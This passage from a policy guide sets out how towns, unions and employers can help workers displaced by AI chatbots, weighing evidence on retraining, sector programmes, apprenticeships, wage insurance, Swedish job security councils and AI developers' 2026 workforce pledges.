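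According to Workshift, workforce policy researcher Rachel Lipson identifies four reasons young people may not get hired. They may lack skills, they may not find the jobs that exist, there may be too few jobs, or they may cost employers more than they can yet produce. The same reasons apply to displaced workers. Training addresses the first problem and search help the second. If there are too few jobs, a course mostly helps its graduates get jobs that would otherwise go to other people.

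An organiser can use the list of nearby vacancies from the earlier checklist to sort people by the help they need. An agent who already qualifies for a vacancy at similar pay needs search help. Someone who lacks only a licence or certificate is a good candidate for training. If a course would not qualify someone for any nearby vacancy, money or help with moving will probably be more useful than training.

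Displaced workers who find a job quickly may still need help. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that most of the financial loss for experienced displaced workers comes from taking lower-paid jobs. An agent who takes the first supermarket job on offer counts as a success in the employment figures but may lose thousands of dollars a year, so the organiser should ask about pay as well as employment.

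International research summarised by CBS News suggests that training works better for people who have been out of work for a long time, while job-search help does relatively well for disadvantaged people. Training had smaller effects on older workers. These findings support offering search help first and reserving training for people who, after a few months, are still looking or have had to accept a large pay cut.

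The exception is someone whose next job clearly requires a licence, because waiting only delays the course. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that support works better before people lose their jobs than afterwards. The Las Vegas casino contract provides six months' notice, which is as long as the average course in the American trials, so an employer could let people train while they are still on the payroll.

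### Which jobs to train for

A course helps people find work only if employers are hiring for the job it leads to. The organiser can start with job advertisements but should also ask nearby employers how many beginners they hired last year, since some advertised jobs require experience that no course provides. The number of trainees matters too, because 115 agents who all train as medical assistants will compete for the same few vacancies.

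Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million federal records from 2017 to 2023 of people who used services under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US workforce law. Among people whose records had enough information on their jobs before and after, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

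Returning to the same occupation may be the best result available to someone whose employer has closed, but it can put someone displaced by a chatbot at risk from the next version of the same tool. These figures mostly describe light help such as career advice and job matching, because fewer than 5% of participants received formal training.

Those who did train moved further from their old occupations. Their most common previous job was customer service representative, at 4.2%. After training, 16.1% drove heavy lorries, 5.2% were registered nurses and 4.8% were licensed practical nurses, who do more basic nursing. All three new jobs require a licence, which limits competition from untrained applicants, and nursing also requires someone to be physically present. Lorry driving is a riskier choice because companies are already developing self-driving lorries.

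Choosing training based on vacancies alone can also lead people into poor jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants go into low-paid support roles such as nursing assistant, where employers always need people but promotion is unlikely. An organiser should therefore find out what people earn five years into the job as well as at the start.

### Staying in the field or leaving it

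People who recommend training for a related job point out that a displaced worker already knows things an outsider would need years to learn. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* gives the example of a former paralegal who knows contract law well enough to spot a clause that an AI agent has made up. The paper argues that such knowledge is scarce, while AI tools are easy to learn. It predicts that training that builds on the old occupation will get people into new work faster than a two-year switch to software engineering, but it doesn't track any trainees to test this.

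There may be few such jobs. In the support centre, sorting out the chatbot's wrong answers took 5% of the original hours, or about five jobs, and the employer will probably give that work to agents it is keeping. Translation has plenty of checking work, but agencies cut the rates for it.

The largest test of the two routes uses the same federal programmes. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared trainees with people who received only job-search help. They paired each of about 108,000 trainees with someone from a similar occupation who had left the programme in the same year and was close in age, education and other respects. The comparison is more believable because the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, even though the researchers had not used earnings to form the pairs.

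Trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the people they were paired with. Trainees who aimed for a job with high AI exposure gained about $1,040, or 29% less. In a revised version of the paper with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed work, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills for working with AI.

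These gains are several times larger than the average in the randomised trials. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may choose people who would have done well anyway. The main sample covers only people with jobs before and after the programme, though including the others hardly changed the estimated gain. The biggest gains also came when employers were short of staff. The randomised average is therefore a safer basis for a budget. The comparison between routes is more reliable than the size of the gains, because much of the selection bias should affect both routes equally.

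Leung and Pei (2023) used records from Ohio to compare unemployed people who enrolled in college courses with similar people who didn't. Three to four years after enrolling, the students earned 6% more than the comparison group. People who changed industry, particularly to health care, accounted for the gains.

But Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25% to 40% of occupations, displaced workers gained by moving into jobs with higher AI exposure. Legal occupations ranked highest, with paralegals the largest group among them. This is some evidence for building on what the law firm's paralegals already know. The data end in 2023, when few law firms had AI agents that could do a paralegal's work unaided, so the advantage may not last.

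For the 23 support agents, the evidence favours moving into less exposed work unless an employer has a specific vacancy that uses their experience, such as a job auditing a software company's chatbot conversations. A general course in using AI at work is much less likely to help if no employer is waiting to hire them.

### Sector programmes

The largest gains in the trials came from sector programmes, which employers in one growing industry help to design and which place graduates in jobs there. A programme of this kind usually works in four steps:

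1. The staff find an industry with unfilled jobs in the area and ask its employers what beginners need to know.
2. They screen applicants with tests and interviews, looking for people who can finish the course and will suit the job.
3. They teach the skills, often for a certificate that employers recognise, and help with problems such as childcare.
4. They introduce graduates to employers and keep coaching them after they start.

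Per Scholas, which began in New York, prepares people for jobs in information technology. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, supports people through community college courses, mostly for jobs in health care. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 a year of training and work placement in fields such as technology and finance. The WorkAdvance trial tested one version of the model with four providers, including Per Scholas.

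Workshift reports that some of these programmes raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, up to ten times the average gain for all training. Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* also describes a trial of a year-long programme for young adults whose description matches Year Up. It reports that the trial split its 2,544 participants at random and that the programme raised average earnings by 30%, or $8,251, in the seventh year.

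Per Scholas and three other programmes screen applicants and accept about one in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The trials are still fair, because the programmes draw lots among people who have already passed the screening. But the results apply only to people who would pass. Applicants whom the staff turn away might have gained much less.

If all 23 agents applied to such a programme, about five would get in. The table compares this with an average programme that takes everyone. It uses Year Up's cost of $28,290 a person, three-fifths of which employers pay as fees for interns, according to Abt Global's *Building back better opportunities for young adults and businesses* (2021).

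| | Average programme | Sector programme |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who get a place | 23 | 5 |
| Total cost | $299,000 | $141,000 |
| Part that employers pay | Usually little | $85,000 |
| Extra earnings per year, all trainees together | $23,000 | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| Agents without a place | 0 | 18 |

The sector programme could produce more extra earnings for less than half the money, but it would leave out most of the agents. The calculation also assumes that a good programme is within reach and would work as well for support agents as it did for its usual trainees, and Year Up, for one, would reject anyone over 24.

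Per Scholas got its results by training people for IT support, and chatbots now handle some of the routine work in that field, such as password resets. A provider with excellent trial results from the 2010s may now be preparing people for a shrinking job, so the organiser also needs recent placement figures.

### Why copies of good programmes fail

Attempts to copy sector programmes have often failed. The Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, had impressive early results, but a copy of its programme failed at all 14 sites, according to The Stochastic Parrot. In the WorkAdvance trial, the gains were much larger at Per Scholas than at the other three providers.

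One reason is that a programme's contacts and judgement are harder to copy than its lessons. According to Workshift, Roodman and Massenkoff think it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills. A new provider can quickly buy the same textbooks, but employers have no reason yet to trust its graduates.

Researchers also don't know which part of the model matters most. The trials test all the parts together, and Roosevelt Institute (2020) argues that screening, introductions to employers and coaching may matter as much as the teaching. A council that copies the course but accepts everyone and leaves graduates to find their own jobs might drop the parts that worked. If screening matters most, though, expanding the programme would lower its results, because the extra places would go to people the original would have rejected.

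Many of the places that want these programmes are unlike the places where researchers tested them. *What Works at Scale?* finds that most trials of workforce programmes are small, do not draw trainees at random from the people they aim to help, and take place mainly in the largest cities. A town with 8,000 jobs may have only two or three employers in the chosen industry, so one hiring freeze could leave a whole class without work.

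The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence-based sector training* recommends staying close to the original model, providing stable and flexible funding, and allowing enough time for results. For a group of 23, buying places from an established provider in the nearest city and paying for travel usually makes more sense than setting up a new programme. A town that expects losses from several employers over several years has more reason to start building its own.

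### Apprenticeships and other providers

Apprenticeships avoid some of these problems because the trainee has an employer from the first day. Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's result in the federal records from −1 to 1, with half the score based on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. Any score above zero counts as an improvement.

| Help received | Share of people who improved | Average score |
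|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% | 0.04 |
| Classroom training for an occupation | 59% | 0.06 |
| On-the-job training | 61% | 0.06 |
| Training customised for an employer | 71% | 0.08 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 0.05 |

Apprenticeships and customised training had the largest share of successes among the main types of help. Job-readiness courses had a slightly higher share (73%), but that figure comes from fewer than 60 people. Apprentices' average score was only a little higher than that of people with no training, so apprenticeships produced more improvements, but mostly small ones. Apprentices' new jobs were on average just as routine as their old ones.

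Selection effects bias all of these figures upward. The analysis leaves out people who dropped out, were still enrolled or left without a job, and they probably had the worst results. Only about 1% of the records contain the occupation codes needed for the score, and the offices that keep good records may also run better programmes. Apprentices have persuaded an employer to hire them, so many would have done well anyway. Jacobs and Canedy don't claim that the apprenticeships caused the difference.

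Their score also measures protection from an older kind of automation. A clerk who moves from entering data to writing reports counts as a success because the clerk has left routine work, but language models are good at writing reports.

Apprenticeships could help beginners, who lose most when employers stop hiring. Lipson points to France, which more than doubled its apprenticeships to a million in five years, partly through large subsidies. Governments risk paying for training that employers would have given anyway, and the skills may go out of date. Apprenticeships also depend on employers wanting beginners, so they are scarcest where employers have stopped hiring them.

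People without access to a sector programme or an apprenticeship often have to choose from a long list of courses. Jacobs and Canedy write that the American voucher system offers over 75,000 programmes without comparable data on their results. They put its spending at around $500 million for 200,000 people, or about $2,500 each, well below the $13,000 average cost in the trials.

Official ratings help a little, but they can be out of date. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* explains that reports from the US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse often miss research from the year before they appear, and sometimes from two or three years before. An organiser should ask each provider for employment and pay figures for everyone who started the course, including those who dropped out, because a provider that counts only its graduates can raise its success rate by losing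 its weakest students.

### Supporting people while they train

For many people who retrain, the lost wages are more than the price of the course. An American support agent on the average pay of $2,866 a month loses up to $17,200 over six months out of work, or less if they would have been unemployed for part of that time anyway. Childcare and travel add to the cost, and people without savings may have to quit the course when a job comes up, even a bad one.

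The income gap can last longer than the course. In Leung and Pei's Ohio records, people who enrolled earned less for the first two years than similar people who did not. If the 6% gain that followed applied to a support agent, it would be worth about $2,060 a year. An agent who gave up the full $17,200 would need more than eight years of that gain to recover it, which is feasible at 30 but probably not at 60.

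In Jacobs and Canedy's records, the share of participants whose results improved also fell with age, from 65% among people aged 20 to 24 to 56% among those in their early forties and 47% among those aged 60 to 64. Older agents may do better with a short course that ends in a definite job offer, or with search help and wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the pay gap in a lower-paid job.

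The employer can shorten the gap by starting the course during the notice period and counting class time as working time. The organiser can help by favouring programmes with paid work, such as apprenticeships or Year Up's internships, and by splitting the course into parts that each lead to a usable certificate, so that someone who has to leave early still has one to show an employer.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for people who lose work because of foreign trade, has combined training with income support, job-search help and relocation allowances. Workshift reports that evidence on the programme is limited, but that Roodman and Massenkoff think it is worth considering for people whose employers clearly dismissed them because of AI. Limiting aid to this group would require a test of whether AI caused the dismissal, like the one described earlier, and would exclude people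 who were never hired.

### Measuring the result

Before-and-after comparisons make almost any course look effective, because people usually sign up just after their earnings have dropped and many would recover without help. Jacobs and Canedy found that over 75% of people who received formal training had higher real earnings afterwards, but they think much of this was earnings returning to normal. They also note that 70% of recent participants in the federal programmes had jobs within a year of leaving, but this figure has no comparison group.

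The fairest way to evaluate a retraining course with too few places is to hold a lottery among suitable applicants and compare those who got in with those who didn't. If a lottery is impossible, the next best comparison is with people from the same occupation, of similar age and previous pay, who received only job-search help. Researchers can also use the fact that some caseworkers send more people to training than others. If job centres assign caseworkers more or less by chance, the difference in their clients' later earnings shows the effect of the training. Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back*, which reports encouraging results from Denmark, links to research of this kind.

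No comparison among the 23 agents could detect an average effect. If 70% of people find work without training and 73% find it with training, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a gain of $8,000 a year, it would need only about 100 people in each group if annual earnings typically vary by about $20,000 around the average.

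The organiser should therefore collect the same information as other towns and pool it with theirs. The basic record is each person's age, previous job and pay, whether they were offered a place, whether they finished, and their work and pay each year afterwards. Follow-up should last at least three or four years. In Ohio, an evaluation that stopped after two years would have found that going to college had made people worse off.

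## Paying for the transition and checking what developers' pledges deliver

Most displaced workers never take a training course, but most lose income, first while they look for work and often again when the new job pays less. Severance and unemployment benefits help with the first loss, and wage insurance helps with the second.

### Severance and unemployment benefit

Severance is a payment from the employer, usually based on length of service. Workers keep it even if they start a new job the next day, so it gives them no reason to delay taking one. Under the Las Vegas casino terms of $2,000 for each year worked, a support agent with five years' service would get $10,000, or about three and a half months' pay. But an agent who immediately finds a better job gets as much as one who is out of work for a year. US federal law doesn't require severance, so a worker without a contract that promises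 it depends on the employer's goodwill.

Unemployment benefit lasts only while someone is out of work. In the United States, it is a joint federal and state programme that replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains. In most states it runs out after 26 weeks. Graduates who haven't found a job don't normally qualify, and neither do most freelance translators.

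The benefit also stops when someone takes a new job, however little it pays. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde, 2007) proposed moving money from existing programmes into an earnings supplement that would last several years. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that losing a job after long service reduces annual earnings by 15–25% for the rest of a career, or about $220,000 for a typical worker, and more for someone who has to change occupation. Few support agents stay long enough to lose that much, because 30 of every 100 leave each year, but a medical secretary with 20 years at one hospital might.

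### Wage insurance

The United States tried wage insurance within Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for people displaced by foreign trade. From 2009, workers aged 50 and over could choose it instead of training. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year received $5,000 a year.

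An American support agent earns about $34,400 a year. If the next job pays 20% less, the agent would receive about $3,440 a year under the same rules, or $6,900 over two years. If all 23 displaced agents took a cut of that size, the payments would total about $158,000, which is roughly half the cost of sending them all on an average course and equal to about ten weeks of the wages saved by using the chatbot.

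The payment should lead people to search harder and accept offers they would have turned down, because a $40,000 job is worth $45,000 while the payments last. But they may settle for bad jobs and be stuck with low pay when the payments end.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested this with Census Bureau records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, who could get wage insurance, with people slightly too young to qualify. Turning 50 has other effects too, such as making disability insurance easier to get, which draws some people out of work. To remove these effects, they subtracted the same difference between age groups among workers whose firms had applied to the programme but whom the Labor Department had turned down.

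Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over those four years they earned more than $18,000 extra, not counting the insurance payments, while workers just too young for the scheme earned $68,630 on average. Almost all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work, and there was little sign that they had settled for worse jobs. They were no more likely to move into a different industry, although supporters had hoped they would be. The government made a net gain because it collected more tax and paid less unemployment benefit.

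This is better evidence than exists for most kinds of help, but it comes from people of about 50, most of whom lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims could use the scheme, so recipients hardly affected anyone else's chances of finding work. If 115 agents in one town all had wage insurance, some would get jobs that their neighbours would otherwise have taken.

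The comparison may also be skewed because workers under 50 had to train to keep their extended unemployment benefit, and people in class are not working. Hyman, Kovak and Leive's simulations suggest that this does not explain their result. However, an earlier paper, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found in Virginia's records that wage insurance and the programme's training might lead to similar long-run employment and earnings.

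Minor eligibility rules can make wage insurance ineffective. A Canadian experiment paid 75% of the gap between workers' old and new pay, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few people used it, and the measured effects were modest. In the American scheme, which had no such deadline, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

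Trade Adjustment Assistance as a whole reached too few people. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that the government approved none of the 26 applications in the programme's first six years, because workers had to show that trade agreements were the main cause of their job loss. Congress loosened the rule in 1974. Approval rates reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in the next two years under an administration that wanted to end the programme. The programme lapsed for new applicants in 2022. A version for AI that required similar proof would have the same problem, especially for workers at small employers. Paying anyone whose new job pays less, whatever the cause, would be simpler but would cost more.

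### Sweden's job security councils

Since the early 1970s, Swedish employers and unions have set up and run job security councils, which coach people who are made redundant. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Transition support* describes about fifteen councils, which together cover most of the labour market. The council for office workers in private firms charges each member company a fee of 0.55% of its wage bill, and the state refunds part of the fee. For the 100-agent support centre, the fee would be about $19,000 a year, a little over half of one agent's pay. TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, a trade-union account, notes that the fee comes out of the money available for pay rises, so workers share the cost.

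The councils start helping people before they sign on as unemployed. When a company announces job cuts, council staff go to the workplace and ask each person what they think they need, a council representative told Apolitical. An adviser then helps them list their skills, write applications and prepare for interviews. The council can also pay for courses. Government Executive (2017) followed a 45-year-old named Autrum, whose counsellor offered money for classes in her own field or another one and kept reassuring her when she doubted she would work again. She found a job at a turbine manufacturer.

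The agreements also top up unemployment benefit. For office workers over 40, the top-up brings their income to 70% of their old salary for up to 130 days. Since 2022, the agreements have also helped people who still have a job and want to prepare for another one, which would suit support agents who expect a chatbot to replace them.

The two largest councils reported that 90% of the people who finished their programmes in 2022 had found a "solution", which includes temporary work, long courses of study and starting a business. The figure is therefore not a re-employment rate, and it doesn't measure how much the coaching helped. Over 85% of displaced Swedes found new jobs within a year, the highest share in the OECD group of rich countries, according to Government Executive, and many of them would have done so without coaching.

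*Early counselling of displaced workers* (2018), from the Swedish research institute IFAU, did have a comparison group. It compares manual workers with short service who just qualified for coaching after mass layoffs with others who just missed out. Coaching made no detectable difference to whether workers became unemployed, for how long, or what they earned, but coached workers' next jobs lasted longer. People with short service probably need help least, so older workers might gain more, but support agents mostly have short service.

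The case for copying the councils therefore depends more on their timing and reach than on proof that coaching works. *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), from the Swedish policy research institute SNS, recommends aiming help at the groups that usually do badly, ideally when they receive notice. For a support centre, that would mean giving everyone an hour with an adviser and keeping the expensive help for the few likely to struggle.

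### What a town can do

Local officials often hear about job losses too late. The US WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which normally means at least 50 people at one site. A support centre that dismisses 23 agents doesn't have to give this notice, even if four other centres in the town each dismiss 23 too. A council can fill this gap by asking large employers once or twice a year which tools they are buying and which posts they have stopped filling. Unions can report the same information. A developer knows where it has sold its chatbot and could give the council a launch calendar without naming customers.

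In the United States, federal workforce law requires every state to provide a rapid-response team once a layoff is certain. The team visits the workplace before people leave, helps them claim benefits and tells them about job-search help and training. The visit works best if nearby employers who are hiring also come, because people then hear about actual vacancies.

Community colleges can help if they plan their courses around those vacancies. A college might ask the local hospital, the council and the larger firms how many beginners each will hire next year, and offer that many places on the matching courses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that RAISE US chose to work with governors because states generally control the college systems.

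The queue formula from the section on absorption gave a wait of about 18 months for each of 115 displaced agents in one town. If the council bought places from colleges in neighbouring towns and doubled the number of people it could move into new work, the wait would be about 13 months. If it persuaded the five employers to launch their chatbots a year or so apart, the wait would be about 11 months. Staggering the launches costs the town nothing in itself, but the employers that go last lose savings, so the council would have to offer them something.

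Large aid packages for a single place can work. After the LKAB mines in northern Sweden cut jobs in 1983 and the shipyard at Uddevalla in the west closed in 1985, the government gave the workers far more help than usual. Researchers followed them until 1999 and compared them with people who lost their jobs in plant closures in 1987 and 1988 without such help. The miners and shipyard workers did better in the long term, including in employment. Swedish employers were short of workers when the help was given, though, and it is hard to tell which part of it mattered.

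It makes sense to spend more where a layoff is large relative to the local labour market, because SNS (2023) found that such layoffs do particular and permanent harm to people's incomes. SNS is more sceptical about paying firms to keep people on shorter hours, which it thinks can slow the movement of workers out of shrinking firms. Such a subsidy is useful in a slump, when the work will return, but 23 jobs replaced by a chatbot probably won't come back.

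### What developers pledged in 2026

The largest pledge is to RAISE US, a nonprofit that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched on 25 June 2026. It began with more than $500 million pledged and a goal of $1 billion over several years. Its anchor partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It started in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch statement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). By 29 October, Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined and total pledges had passed $735 million, according to Allen's *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (2026).

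| Pledge | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE US | Over $735 million | Pilots with states and employers, apprenticeships, policy research |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Trials and evaluations of public policies |
| Anthropic's Claude Corps | $150 million | Fellows who help nonprofits to use AI |
| Autodesk | $350 million | Preparation for what the company calls "AI jobs" |
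| Meta | $115 million | Training that ends in a guaranteed data centre job |
| Google | $50 million | Training for skilled trades |

These amounts shouldn't be added together, because Anthropic, Autodesk and Google also back RAISE US, which does not disclose individual donations. They are also promises, and much less work has started. RAISE US is supporting an AI-powered career-advice platform in Arkansas. According to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US*, it plans to extend the state's paid service year for school leavers into health care and education. It also plans to create a competitive fund there for new ways of helping people change careers, and an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start a business. RAISE US has a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association, and the two will present their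 findings in February 2027, according to the association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. Researchers are helping RAISE US prepare trials of wage insurance. After four months, it was too early to tell whether any displaced workers had found jobs through these efforts.

Anthropic's two pledges are at a similar stage. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) found "scant details" about the research fund when the company announced it in June. Anthropic has since said it will make large grants for outside research on the policies in its economic framework, including wage insurance. Claude Corps will start with 100 fellows, with a goal of 1,000 at up to 400 nonprofits. Each fellow earns $85,000 plus benefits, and host organisations get a $10,000 grant, according to The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*. The programme gives some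 young people a start, but selection doesn't depend on whether applicants have lost work to AI.

Even the full $735 million is small beside the possible need, at about $120 for each of the 6.1 million Americans in occupations that are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. It would pay for about 56,500 training places at average cost, or about 131,000 wage insurance claims at $5,600 each, the average paid to recipients under Trade Adjustment Assistance. It could help all the displaced workers in a few occupations or fund research nationwide, but it is too small to serve as a safety net.

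### Whether developers should pay, and for what

Developers have money now, and Congress has not acted. In *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026), Raimondo said she had little hope of bold federal action in the next few years and expected Congress to copy whatever had worked in the states. Sam Manning, who co-wrote the ranking of vulnerable occupations, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state pilots were a good way to learn what works for different kinds of workers. Developers also know from their own records which tasks are moving to their tools before official statistics can show it. They profit from the change, so they bear some responsibility for its costs, although employers decide to cut the jobs.

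The first objection is that AI companies decide for themselves what they owe. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," Bella DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the very rich, said in a report carried by WOKV. She thinks the public should decide instead, and that governments should do their own research on AI's harms. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* raises the same doubt about RAISE US, whose backers gain most when employers adopt AI.

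RAISE US has partly addressed this by keeping corporate money out of its Policy Lab, which will write its recommendations. But Raimondo also co-leads a separate commission on AI and work that Google funds. Harry Holzer, a member of that commission, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would not hesitate to discuss taxing AI companies' excess profits. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed taxes on "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income if demand for labour falls permanently, so the fear that developers will support only cheap policies is too simple. Developers are more likely to influence which ideas are tried first.

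Claude Corps also has a commercial side. As The Next Web pointed out, fellows train on Claude, and the nonprofits they assist build their work around it. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, says the programme helps nonprofits use AI more effectively. It may do that well, but it supports AI adoption, and a charity that used it to manage with fewer clerks would add to displacement.

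The most serious objection is that little of the money goes to workers displaced by the developers' tools. Losing a job to a chatbot does not entitle a worker to any of these funds. RAISE US asks the employers in its coalition to speak publicly for workforce transition and help design pilots, but it did not make membership depend on how they treat their own staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that two of its backers, Workday and IBM, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts.

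Developers can still reasonably spend money on research, because good trials cost much less than good programmes. Suppose 70% of displaced workers under 50 find a job within a year, and wage insurance raises that to 78%, an increase at the low end of the effect for people aged 50. A trial would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $6,900 per person, payments to the insured group would cost about $3.2 million, less than half a percent of what RAISE US has raised. Every state could use the results to decide whether to offer the scheme to younger workers. However, Anthropic has said it is willing to fund pilots on questions where randomised trials might add little. A pilot without a comparison group would leave a town no surer whether the programme works, and most of the training figures have the same limitation.

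### Five questions to ask about a pledge

A union, council or journalist can test any pledge with five questions. The table applies them to RAISE US as it stood in late October 2026.

| Question | What a good answer looks like | RAISE US |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | A rule that people can check for themselves, including contractors and people never hired | Depends on the state and the pilot |
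| What is paid? | An amount per person and a date, separate from the total promised | A running total of promises; donors' shares are private |
| Who evaluates it? | Someone the donor can't dismiss, with a comparison group chosen in advance | Academic partners; the Policy Lab takes no corporate money |
| What is published? | Results for everyone who started, including failures | First findings with the governors due in February 2027 |
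| What happens if it fails? | Another form of help for participants, or money back | It plans to expand what works; no fallback for participants announced |

RAISE US does well on evaluation for such a young organisation, and it says it will measure success by whether workers get good jobs and keep them. A developer could give better answers to the first two questions on a much smaller scale. In its chatbot contract, it could promise any agent who loses a job within a year of the launch half the difference between their old and new pay for two years. At the support centre this would cost at most about $158,000 if all 23 took a 20% pay cut, and the developer could recover it through the chatbot's price.

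Pledges are voluntary, so a donor can stop giving when profits fall or its interest fades, whereas a port employer that breaks its technology rules must pay $10,000 a day. Anthropic concedes that voluntary action by companies "isn't a substitute for a government response". Two bills from 2026 would provide one. The *TAA Modernization Act* (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2026) would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, with separate parts for communities and community colleges. Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up a National Workforce Transition Fund tied to temporary tax changes for AI data centres, according to PolicyRisk's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026). The fund would give priority to displaced workers, people whose wages have fallen, and recent graduates, whom unemployment benefit and severance both leave out.
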